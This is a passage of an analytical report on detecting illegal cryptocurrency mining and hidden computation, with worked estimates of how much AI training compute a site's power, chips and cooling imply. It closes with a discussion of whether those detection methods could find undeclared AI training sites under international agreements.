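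The research centre's results still give Iran a good reason to pursue illegal miners. The centre calculates that without them, the share of summer hours with no shortage would rise from 5.2% to 33.6%, which implies that the shortage was smaller than the miners' load in more than a quarter of summer hours. But the share of hours with a shortage of more than 10,000 MW would fall only from 17.9% to 12.3%, so most of the severe shortages would remain.

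After the research centre published its report, Allahdad endorsed its figure of 1,200 MW, well below the nearly 2,000 MW he had given 14 months earlier. Other politicians have given higher figures. Salimi claimed in 2026 that illegal mining was using 3,750 MW at more than 13,000 farms. That works out to 288 kW per farm, enough to run 82 S21s, but the sites inspectors have found contained an average of 18 machines.

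Salimi also said the authorities had seized 267,000 machines in the Iranian year ending in March 2026. That can't be right if the total since 2020 is 291,108 and most of those seizures came earlier. He probably mistook a running total for a yearly one. Javan then said his 3,750 MW equaled the consumption of four provinces, but Tavanir had made the same comparison for its 1,018 MW of seized machines.

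The government's critics also have reasons to cite high figures. A Bloomberg analyst cited by Infobae says the military controls 70% of Iran's mining, and the commentary on Gooya News blames the Revolutionary Guards. If they are right, officials who blame thieves in villas are protecting the largest miners. But nobody has published the electricity readings or site lists that would show who owns the machines.

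### Kazakhstan and Russia

Kazakhstan had a similar internet shutdown during protests in January 2022, and its effect was much easier to see. The world's hashrate fell by more than a tenth within about a day, which is roughly consistent with the country's 18% share of the network on Cambridge's map for August 2021. If Iran had only 1% of the network in 2025, the same test could not have worked there, because chance alone changes the weekly average hashrate by about 3%.

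Russia uses household electricity consumption to look for illegal mining. People can mine without registering if they use no more than 6,000 kWh a month, enough for two S21s. In regions that ban mining, the tax service and prosecutors receive information about excessive growth in residential consumption, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the parliament's newspaper. This makes it risky to run a dozen machines at home, but a miner who stays close to normal consumption or bypasses the meter would escape notice.

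Russia has extended its mining bans as miners have strained more of the grid. The National's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026) notes that Russia banned mining in several places in 2025. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that the government added Moscow, the surrounding region and parts of the Kursk region from 15 August 2026 until the end of 2032. The energy ministry had warned that new mines could leave those areas short of power. Miners may have moved there from regions with earlier bans, but that would look the same as growth in new mining.

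The figures used earlier to check Luxor's map also give a rough estimate of how much mining capacity the Russian authorities miss. The 175 EH/s that Luxor attributes to Russia would draw 3.4 GW if every machine were an S21 and cooling added 10%, or 5.4 GW at the average efficiency in Cambridge's 2024 survey. The energy ministry puts the capacity of Russian mines at 2.3 to 2.7 GW, which leaves between 0.7 and 3.1 GW unaccounted for. This estimate depends on Luxor being right about Russia's share. If the true share were a fifth lower, the low end of the estimate would fall to about zero.

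### Insiders and private generators

Electricity readings are only useful if someone acts on them honestly. The research centre says some of Iran's illegal miners use the electricity that power stations set aside for their own equipment. This power never reaches a distribution transformer, so the energy balance used in Malaysia wouldn't reveal the mining. Installing mining machines in a power station would also be difficult without help from someone who works there. The centre recommends analysing the stations' internal consumption, and Allahdad has called for an investigation of conflicts of interest.

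Tips don't depend on the utility's own staff to notice a problem. But the police still have to follow up, and neighbours may be reluctant to report a site that has armed guards or that they believe belongs to the military.

The utility cannot see miners who generate their own power. Salimi claims that illegal miners use 14 million litres of diesel, but this may not be evidence of a large number of private generators. Tavanir equates one machine's daily electricity with 24 litres of diesel, or about 3.5 kWh per litre. At that rate, 14 million litres a day corresponds to 2,040 MW, so Salimi's figure may just be Tavanir's usual estimate of mining on the grid, converted into fuel.

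The bill before parliament covers gas and other fuels as well as electricity. A gas generator adds no load to local cables, but it burns fuel that Iran's power stations need in winter. To find one, inspectors would have to look at gas consumption, fuel deliveries or heat. If an internet shutdown stopped the mining machines it powers, the Bitcoin network would lose their hashes, but demand on the electricity grid wouldn't fall.

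## Telling mining from other work on the same computer

Universities, companies and cloud providers run computers around the clock, so high, steady electricity use at their sites doesn't suggest mining. To find a miner there, the operator has to look at individual machines and distinguish mining from other calculations.

### Cryptojacking

Cryptojacking is mining on someone else's computer without permission. Tekiner, Acar and colleagues (2021) describe two main types in *SoK*. Some attackers put a mining script in a web page, where it runs in visitors' browsers while the page is open. Others install a mining program on the computer itself. Miners have turned up even on well-guarded servers. The US Department of Defense found one that had earned 35.4 units of the cryptocurrency Monero, and Russian authorities arrested several scientists for putting miners on the servers of a nuclear weapons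 research centre.

Attackers often choose Monero because its developers designed its algorithm to run well on ordinary processors and to exclude ASICs. Monero also makes payments hard to trace. Antivirus software often misses cryptojacking programs because they don't damage files or steal data, and so resemble any other demanding program.

### Three computers in Rio de Janeiro

In *Crypto-Hotwire* (2021), Coutinho, Pires and colleagues studied mining at their own institution, the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, where people could sit down at a computer and start a miner. The university received 144 notifications of mining between 17 January and 28 February 2018, but only about three machines triggered them. The monitoring system restarted its count at midnight, so it probably reported the same computers again each day.

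The system found them by inspecting network traffic, not by measuring power. Staff then searched the machines' files and browser histories in person. One user had logged in to two Bitcoin pools and left a file with his login details on the computer, which let the staff see when each mining session started and ended.

Coutinho and colleagues ran a Monero miner on three computers like those they had found. Monitoring software showed that the computers drew between 21 and 40 watts each. One S21 uses as much electricity as 88 of the 40-watt machines, so the university's electricity meter could hardly have revealed three of them.

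Three of the slower computers would each have earned about R$0.28 (Brazilian reais) a day. The paper gives R$5.61 for the fastest model, but that model's hashrate was only twice as high, so the correct figure is probably R$0.56. The paper compares these daily earnings with electricity costs of R$62 to R$118, but at an assumed price of R$0.70 per kWh, those amounts would cover about two months of mining. A day's electricity would cost R$1.06 to R$2.02, about four to seven times the earnings. The mining was therefore profitable only because the university paid for the electricity.

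The mining computers also sent and received no more data than three others running ordinary desktop programs, so an administrator looking for unusually heavy traffic would have missed them. The university found them by spotting their connections to mining pools. Coutinho and colleagues didn't build an automatic detector, so they report no false-alarm rate and didn't test whether a slower miner would have escaped detection.

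### Recognising encrypted traffic

Administrators can block known pool addresses, but pools change them and some miners connect through a relay. Most pools now also offer encryption, which prevents the administrator from reading the messages. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead recognises mining from the size and timing of packets, the small units in which computers send data. In the paper's recordings, more than half of the mining packets were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with less than 10% of ordinary packets. The recording of ordinary Monero mining contained only about 41 packets a minute, or a few kilobytes.

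Researchers trained a classifier on roughly equal amounts of mining and normal traffic, and it achieved 99% precision and sensitivity. They then tested the approach on six hours of traffic from a university campus. Of the 28,074 encrypted connections, 150 were mining and the rest were activities such as web browsing, video calls and downloads. At a sensitive setting, the classifier found 132 of the 150, or 88%. It also wrongly flagged 3.85% of the others, about 1,075 connections, so its precision was only 11%. As with electricity meters, when mining is rare, even a small false-alarm rate means most alarms are false.

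When its classifier flags an address as suspicious, CryptoCatch contacts the address while posing as a miner and looks for the kind of reply a pool would send. This works much better than running the classifier again. It removed every false alarm in the campus test, but it couldn't recover the 18 mining connections the classifier had missed. In a separate test, 147 of 149 pool addresses gave a recognisable reply. The other two served browser miners and seem to answer only registered users.

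A pool could avoid this check by ignoring strangers, and a miner could hide the traffic pattern by using a VPN or padding the packets. Shi and colleagues didn't test such disguises or report results for miners running at reduced speed. Other work on the same computer should matter less, because it uses separate network connections. Their system can't distinguish authorized mining from unauthorized mining, so someone still has to check whether the traffic belongs to a research project.

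### Counting events inside the processor

Processors have built-in counters for events such as reading from memory or failing to find data in the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) used these counters to identify mining on two laptops. The researchers recorded 28 types of event ten times a second while running miners for 11 cryptocurrencies and, separately, 11 ordinary programs, including video encoding, a Skype call, a game, a molecular simulation, a stress test and one machine-learning program.

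The best classifier separated mining from the other programs with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. Five-second recordings gave almost the same accuracy. The method works because a miner repeats the same sequence of operations, so some events occur much more often than others. Mining relies mainly on arithmetic for some currencies and on memory access for others, which gives each currency a different pattern. The classifier could therefore also identify the currency, with almost 99% accuracy.

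Changing the mining program made little difference to the classifier's accuracy, which stayed above 99% when Gangwal and colleagues trained it on one Bitcoin miner and tested it on another. The programs came from different developers but all had to compute the same hashes.

The test was easier than real use would be. It used the same 11 ordinary programs as the training, so the results don't show how often the classifier would mislabel an unfamiliar program as a miner. Each program also ran alone. Gangwal and colleagues assumed that miners would run at full speed to maximise their income, so they didn't test throttled miners. A pattern recorded on one processor model was useless on another, so a university with many processor models would need a set of recordings for each.

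### Steady loads on graphics cards

Some cryptojackers use graphics cards, which compute hashes faster than ordinary processors. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) looked for two signs of mining in a card's built-in readings. The first was a high and steady load, which averaged 92% with a standard deviation below 3.1. The load from most of the ordinary programs varied more, with a standard deviation of at least 4.7. The second sign was memory use, because mining filled at least 96% of the card's memory.

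Tanana's detector found 8 of 10 mining set-ups. It also flagged one of five ordinary programs, PassMark, which tests a computer's performance. The other four were another performance test, a 3D modelling program, a game and a YouTube video. Five programs are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and none of them trained an AI model. Tanana leaves open whether the method would work on a card that was mining and training a model at the same time.

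The two missed miners kept changing their load between 60% and 90%. If their load averaged 75%, they gave up about 18% of their hashrate compared with a miner at 92%, a small loss for escaping a detector that relies on steady load.

### The magnetic signal

A graphics card's power cable produces a magnetic field that changes with the current. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MagTracer*, measured this field with a three-dollar sensor on the outside of the computer. They found that mining produces a regular pulse, because the card works on a large batch of hashes at once and then starts the next batch. The number of pulses per second is

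pulse frequency = hashes per second ÷ hashes in each batch.

One of their cards, the GTX 1080 Ti, has 28 processing units that can each handle 800 hashes at a time, so a batch is 22,400 hashes. At 33 million hashes per second, the card starts 1,473 batches a second (33,000,000 ÷ 22,400). Other currencies have different hashrates and need different amounts of the card's resources, so on this card the detector looks for a pulse that repeats between 827 and 1,628 times a second.

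The mining algorithm alternates between arithmetic and reading from memory, and the pulse disappeared when Xiao and colleagues removed either part. Heavy computation alone therefore doesn't create the pulse, which helped them distinguish mining from other demanding work. They compared mining with 80 ordinary tasks, including 13 that trained deep-learning models. Thirty-six of these used more than 99% of the graphics card, so a rule that flagged any card above 99% would have wrongly flagged 45% of the 80 tasks.

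MagTracer correctly identified 98.6% of the mining recordings, each about a second long. Its false-alarm rate was at most 0.69% on any of the 14 card models, though the two AMD models ran only ten of the ordinary tasks. At the average rate of 0.31%, checking a computer every second would produce about 270 false alarms a day. An operator could reduce these by waiting for many positive results in a row, unless one program repeatedly triggered the detector.

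Xiao and colleagues also tried to make the miner harder to find. The table shows the share of mining recordings that MagTracer still identified.

| Test | Mining recordings identified |
|---|---:|
| Card models included in training | 98.6% |
| 13 card models not included in training | 83.3% on average, 49% at worst |
| Miner paused for less than 77% of the time | Over 81% |
| Other programs running, mining slowed by less than 79% | Over 96.5% |
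| Heavy graphics programs running, mining slowed by more than 79% | Under 50% |
| Two mining algorithms running at once | 70.6% |

A miner that pauses long enough to become hard to detect loses more than three-quarters of its income. Sharing the card with a demanding game hides the pulse better but leaves the miner with only about a fifth of its normal hashrate. Xiao and colleagues ran the miner alongside various programs, including three deep-learning tasks, but only heavy games and graphics tests hid it.

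Running two mining algorithms together is a cheaper disguise, because the miner can still earn a reasonable income. But the 70.6% detection rate applies to a single one-second recording. The sensor could record a miner thousands of times over several hours, so the detector would probably find it unless it kept missing it for the same reason.

The event counters and the magnetic sensor both work because mining repeats one fixed calculation continuously. Miners can change their software or slow it down, but they can't choose an easier calculation, because the network would reject the result. The traffic detector relies on a similar constraint, since miners have to use messages that their pool understands. AI developers don't have to run the same calculation as everyone else, so a detector can't identify their work in quite the same way.

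### How much power readings add

The magnetic sensor indirectly measures changes in a card's current. Xiao and colleagues got an even clearer signal by measuring the power line directly, but they had to cut into the cable. A card's built-in power sensor requires no cutting but typically takes only about 100 readings a second. Recording a pulse that repeats 1,473 times a second requires at least 2,946 readings a second, so the built-in sensor is about 30 times too slow. A smart meter that records one value every 15 minutes cannot record the pulse either.

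Slow power readings can still show how hard a computer is working, and a detector can combine them with other evidence. Tanana describes a study by Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth that detected 99.86% of mining on graphics cards, using each card's power, load, memory use, temperature and fan speed. That result doesn't show how much the power reading contributed. It probably added little to the load reading, because power and load usually rise together.

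Once an operator has event counters or network traffic, a slow power trace adds little evidence that a particular program is mining. It is more useful for checking the computer's own reports. An attacker who controls the machine could alter the counters or the built-in power readings, but couldn't remotely change the readings of a separate meter at the socket. If the computer reports an idle graphics card while the meter shows several hundred watts, the operator has good reason to inspect the computer, whatever program is running.

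## Estimating AI computation from electricity

AI has no public counterpart to Bitcoin's hashrate. A finished AI model contains no record of the computation used to train it, and most developers don't disclose the amount. Electricity data are also scarce. Google researchers reported that machine learning used 10% to 15% of the company's energy from 2019 to 2021, but Google has since stopped publishing the share, as de Vries-Gao (2025) notes in *Artificial intelligence*.

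A large site's power supply is harder to keep secret, because the site needs permits, substations and rows of cooling equipment. An analyst who knows the power can reverse the Bitcoin calculation and estimate computation from electricity.

### One site, two generations of chip

Researchers count AI computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of them a single addition or multiplication. The formula is

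computation = site power × time × share used for the task × peak FLOP per joule of site power × utilisation.

The share is the fraction of the site's power that goes to the work being estimated, such as training one model. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the work achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. The Bitcoin formula needs neither term, because a mining machine can only compute hashes and does so at close to its full rate.

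Nvidia's H100, the main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s) for 16-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server adds 79%, based on De Vries-Gao's figures, for a total of 1.25 kW per chip, and a PUE of 1.12 raises that to 1.4 kW. A 100-megawatt site could therefore run about 71,000 H100s and perform at most 7.06 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule.

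Suppose the whole site trains one model for 90 days (7.78 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

10⁸ W × 7.78 × 10⁶ s × 1 × 7.06 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This site would reach that level in about four days, using 10 GWh, or as much electricity as 3,900 S21 mining machines use in a month.

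Figures for a 2026 chip are available from the research organisation Epoch AI, which gives the capacity of large AI sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak rate for 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists a Meta site in Aiken with 58,300 of Nvidia's B300 chips, equivalent to 147,000 H100s, with 129 megawatts of power. Each B300 therefore has a peak rate of about 5,000 TFLOP/s and needs 2.2 kW, or 2.66 kW with 20% added for cooling. The 100-megawatt site could run 37,700 of them. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would compute 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Computing 10²⁵ FLOP would take a day and a half and use 3.7 GWh.

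Most of that improvement comes from the number format. Chips, including the H100, can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, with some loss of precision. Using 8-bit numbers would raise the H100 site's total to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the newer chip adds only a third to that. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, but a developer can use 16-bit numbers for all or part of a run without outsiders being able to tell.

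The 1.4 kW figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI adds 14% for equipment outside the servers, such as network switches, and at least 20% for cooling on the hottest days, which would bring an H100 to about 1.7 kW. That figure is better if the 100 megawatts is the most the site can draw. If the 100 megawatts is a meter reading, a lower figure may be right, because chips seldom average their full rated power. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) include a separate ratio for this when they calculate the energy used in training in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. De Vries-Gao uses 65% for the same purpose and calls it the utilisation rate, but it describes how hard the hardware is working, not how much of its peak arithmetic rate it achieves. A chip can draw most of its rated power while achieving 40% of its peak arithmetic rate.

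### A range of more than fifty to one

Computation per megawatt differs widely between sites. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates from *Colossus 2*, *Colossus 1*, the changelog and *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The power figures cover the computing equipment but not its cooling.

| Site | Power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
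| Anthropic, Lake Mariner | 210 MW | 293,000 | 1,395 |
| OpenAI, Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 812 |
| Anthropic and Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| Huawei, Wuhu | 197 MW | 53,000 | 269 |

New Carlisle has the most power of any site Epoch AI tracks, but Colossus 2 and Abilene both have more computing capacity. Lake Mariner, which has Google's latest chips, has five times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Wuhu, where Epoch AI assumes a mix of older and newer Huawei chips and a weakened Nvidia chip made for China.

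The other inputs widen the range further. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model, including experiments, failed attempts and testing, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final training run alone. Even at a site used only to develop one model, the final run's share of the computation is therefore between 25% and 83%. The utilisation range below is an assumption.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
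|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 269 | 1,395 | 5.2 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2.0 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Share used for the final run | 25% | 83% | 3.3 |
| All four combined | | | 58 |

With a PUE of 1.2, a site that draws exactly 100 megawatts for 90 days could have used anywhere from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on its final run, a more than 50-fold range. For the example Bitcoin network, the Cambridge index's upper bound was only about two to three and a half times its lower bound, depending on which machine was used to calculate the lower bound.

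Both comparisons use extremes, and all four inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. If they vary independently, a more realistic combined range is about ninefold. Other evidence can also narrow the full 58-fold range. If an analyst knows that a site has Nvidia chips like those at the two Colossus sites, the range falls to about 16-fold. If the analyst knows the exact chips and the number format, it falls to 5.6-fold, which is still wider than the Cambridge bounds.

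The share of electricity that goes to training is the hardest input to narrow. According to de Vries-Gao, most of Google's AI electricity from 2019 to 2021 went to inference, the running of finished models for users, and inference has probably grown since. A site that used 90% of its power for inference would have only 10% left for all development. A site that did no training could draw as much power as one that trained continuously.

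### Why profit doesn't reveal the chips

Mining hardware also varies in efficiency. An old S9 machine uses 5.6 times as much energy per hash as an S21, about the same ratio as between Lake Mariner and Wuhu. Cambridge narrows the range by excluding unprofitable machines. This method would work for AI only if electricity cost enough to make owners retire inefficient chips.

Energy is a small part of the cost of training a frontier model. For the models that Cottier and colleagues examined, which date from before 2024, energy averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy for the final training run. For the four models where they also counted staff and experiments, energy was 2% to 6% of the total cost. In the example Bitcoin network, miners spent 73% of their income on electricity.

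Newer figures give a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that building a site costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or $7.6 billion a year if written off over five years. At five cents per kWh, electricity to run the equipment and its cooling at full power would add $530 million to $610 million a year, about 7% of the combined annual cost.

AI chips rent for many times the cost of their electricity, so they are far from any profitability threshold. Robonomics' *SpaceX*, an investor's blog post, reports that Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. With cooling, each chip needs about 3 kW, so its electricity costs 15 cents an hour at the Cambridge price of 5 cents per kWh. Electricity would have to cost about $3.80 per kWh to equal the rent, whereas an S21's break-even price in March 2026 was between 5 and 9 cents.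 The Google deal may be unusually expensive, but even at $5 per chip-hour, the post's estimate for another customer, the break-even price would be about $1.70 per kWh.

Old chips can therefore stay in use for a long time. An H100 at 1.7 kW costs less than 9 cents an hour to power, so its owner has no reason to unplug it as long as someone will pay more than that to use it. Colossus 1 has been running since 2024 and still contains H100s, but Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of its capacity.

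A model earns nothing while it is being trained. A developer pays for the training in the hope of selling the finished model, or because falling behind a competitor would cost more. The Decoder reports that SpaceX's stock-market filing showed billions of dollars in AI losses and plans to spend more on turbines. A miner in debt also keeps running while its income covers its electricity. But nobody outside an AI company can put a value on a half-trained model the way they can look up a miner's income per terahash.

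A shortage of power gives owners some reason to replace inefficient chips, because a site that can't get more megawatts can grow only by computing more per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site will grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents by 2028, while its power rises only from 237 to 395 megawatts. How fast owners can make this change depends on which chips they can buy. Huawei's sites use less efficient chips because export controls limit what Chinese companies can import. Analysts have to look at chip supply to learn the mix of chips.

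### Counting chips at the packaging stage

De Vries-Gao estimates Bitcoin's electricity use from miners' income, but estimates AI's from chip manufacturing capacity. Most AI chips go through a single process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, called CoWoS, which joins a processor and its memory on a thin layer of silicon. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. TSMC couldn't keep up with demand in 2023 or 2024, so an analyst can use its capacity to estimate roughly how many chips it made in those years.

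The silicon layers come from round wafers, and the size of each layer determines how many fit on one. Industry analysts estimated that TSMC could process 327,400 wafers in 2024 and that Nvidia used about 158,000 of them. De Vries-Gao set aside 43,000 for Nvidia's new Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. The rest went to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, at 29 chips per wafer:

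115,059 wafers × 29 ≈ 3.34 million chips.

Adding 0.8 million for 2023 gives 4.1 million Hoppers. Together with Nvidia's other chips and AMD's, these had a combined rated power of 3.8 GW. The two companies used only 57% of TSMC's capacity, so de Vries-Gao scaled the figure up to 6.7 GW for all makers, then to 12 GW for complete servers. He assumed that the servers draw 65% of their rated power and that the PUE is 1.2, which gives 9.4 GW for everything made in 2023 and 2024. Using 55% and 1.1 instead gives 7.3 GW, and using 75% and 1.3 gives 11.7 GW. TSMC planned to double its capacity again, so he projected 23 GW by the end of 2025, more than Bitcoin mining uses.

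Scaling from 57% to 100% is a weak step because most of the remaining wafers went into custom chips, such as Google's, whose size and power draw he couldn't find. The wafer counts also come from analysts who don't publish their models.

Nvidia's revenue provides a check on one part of the estimate, the number of Blackwell chips for 2024. De Vries-Gao got 301,000 by assuming only seven chips per wafer, half of what Morgan Stanley's analysts expected, because Blackwell chips were proving difficult to package. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell in the quarter ending in January 2025 and estimates a price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip. That implies sales of 260,000 to 330,000 chips, which supports his cautious assumption unless many more were packaged and waiting to ship.

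Epoch AI uses the same kind of calculation to count all of Nvidia's chips, dividing the revenue from each generation by an estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since disclosed how many chips the company had sold outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips, compared with Huang's 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, compared with his 3 million. The Blackwell estimate, which was 15% too low, is the better test of the model because Epoch AI had adjusted its Hopper prices partly to fit the disclosure.

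The two methods differ by more than their totals show, because Epoch AI has the higher total but the lower estimate of chip power. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, compared with de Vries-Gao's 23 GW. Epoch AI's figure assumes every chip runs at full power and multiplies chip power by 2.5 to account for everything else at the site. Without that multiplier, the chips themselves need 12 GW. Without de Vries-Gao's assumptions, his figure is about 16 GW, roughly a third more. Some of that difference may be chips that TSMC had packaged but its customers hadn't yet sold.

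A third estimate is lower than both. eWeek's *AI Data Centers’ Environmental Footprint Goes Beyond Energy Use* summarises a United Nations University report that put data centres' electricity use at 448 TWh in 2025 and AI's share at about 20%, which is an average of about 10 GW. De Vries-Gao's figures rise from 9.4 to 23 GW during the same year, averaging about 16 GW.

These totals are as uncertain as the early estimates for Bitcoin. They are also less useful than hashrate, because a chip count gives the most that the world's AI hardware could compute, while Bitcoin's difficulty reflects work that miners have done. A chip count also can't show where the chips are or who is using them.

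### Estimating one site from its cooling

The equipment that removes a data centre's heat usually stands outside or on the roof. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling in satellite images, counts the units and their fans, and estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. It then calculates

power for computing = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

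The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI multiplies by a PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others, to get the whole site's maximum draw. Where it can, it compares the result with other documents, such as air-quality permits, which often list the backup generators. The largest sites, however, increasingly have too few generators to cover their full load.

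One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's cooling model estimates their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit states how much water the towers handle, and standard conversions from that amount give about 212 megawatts. Most checks agree less closely. Where another estimate was available, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI tuned the model on the same data, which partly explains the agreement. A separate analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

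Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which remove far more heat. As a result, it estimated 1.5 GW for one building, which was impossible for a building of that size.

The best-documented test of such estimates is Colossus 2, a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In August 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers there and estimated that they could cool about 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. SpaceX's stock-market filing later gave 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts for the first group of machines. Satellite images also showed that Musk had exaggerated the site's power use. He announced in January 2026 that it was running at a gigawatt, but Epoch AI could find only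 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware.

The current figure of 946 megawatts is based mainly on SpaceX's filing rather than on the images. The filing describes three groups of machines with a combined power of at least 830 megawatts, the last of them still a planned expansion. Epoch AI adds its standard 14% for other computing equipment to reach 946. The cooling equipment suggests about 850 megawatts and the gas turbines about 900, which persuaded Epoch AI that SpaceXAI had completed the expansion by June. The data firm Cleanview counted turbines with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW in May, when the site had no grid supply. Computing equipment drawing 946 megawatts at a PUE of 1.4 would need all of that, leaving no reserve, so the site probably draws less than its full capacity.

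Analysts can disagree by more when there is no company filing. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, and that Epoch AI publishes its method but not the details of how it interprets images. Estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 nearly doubled between April and June 2026.

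Converting power to computation adds another error. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers them from the owner's purchases and the site's opening date. In November 2026 it revised its assumptions about the chips at Huawei's Wuhu site. The estimated power fell by 1%, from 199 to 197 megawatts, but the estimated computing capacity fell by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. If Colossus 2 devoted all its chips to one model at 40% utilisation, it could compute 10²⁵ FLOP in just over three hours. But Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use the site, and its power supply doesn't show how they divide its computing capacity.

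Adding up the sites in Epoch AI's database undercounts the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 45% of it in November 2026, with a likely range of 30% to 78%. Smaller sites are easy to miss, and so are some large ones, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside.

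## Detecting undeclared AI computation by power use

An undeclared site is one that its owner is required to report, under a law or an international agreement, but doesn't. A site missing from Epoch AI's database isn't necessarily undeclared, since it can be missing because nobody has noticed it. Researchers have proposed several agreements that would restrict the training of large AI models, and inspectors enforcing one would have to look for undeclared sites. Utilities and police already have experience finding hidden miners, but only some of their methods would work for AI.

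### Would the methods that caught miners work?

Large AI clusters are easier to detect than small mining operations because they use much more power. A miner needs only a house, but 10,000 H100s need about 14 megawatts at the 1.4 kW per chip calculated earlier. That is as much as 4,000 S21s, or about a hundred homes like the 134 kW example in Kuwait. A site that large needs a substation, industrial cooling equipment and, in most countries, planning permission, so the utility would know about it before it opened.

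The utility might still not know what the site was for. A miner's flat load stands out among homes, but many large customers also have flat loads. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, legal cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres. It cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. A utility has few enough of these customers to send an inspector to all of them, which it could not do with a million homes.

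The energy balance catches miners who bypass the meter, but it would be little use for detecting undeclared AI computation. Electricity is only about 7% of the annual cost of a large AI site, so its owner has little reason to steal it. If the owner pays for all the electricity the site uses, the balance will show none missing.

National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal a single AI site. George and colleagues estimated that China's mining ban cut consumption in four provinces by about 5%. A one-gigawatt AI site would have added less than 1% there, well within that estimate's margin of error, and its load would have grown over months rather than all at once. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites as a precedent economists who compared China's electricity consumption with its reported economic growth and suggested that the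 growth figures were exaggerated. That comparison can expose a discrepancy in a whole economy, but a single site is too small to cause one.

An internet shutdown, which stopped miners in Iran and Kazakhstan, wouldn't work either. The chips in a training run exchange most of their data over the site's internal network, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe the outside traffic as modest and intermittent. A developer who had already copied the training data to the site could keep training without an internet connection.

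Tips are more promising. They led to 39% of the discoveries of illegal mining in Iran. A large AI site needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom could report it. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government could stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews. Smaller sites employ fewer people who could report them.

### How small a site can be and still stand out

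Koopmanschap and Barten examined how sites of different sizes would look to a utility and to a satellite. They assumed 1 kW per H100, slightly less than the figure used above.

| Number of H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Customers with similar loads |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, mines, ordinary data centres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
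| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of US businesses |

Satellites are best at finding the largest data centres. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings of that size have cooling towers. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. An image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

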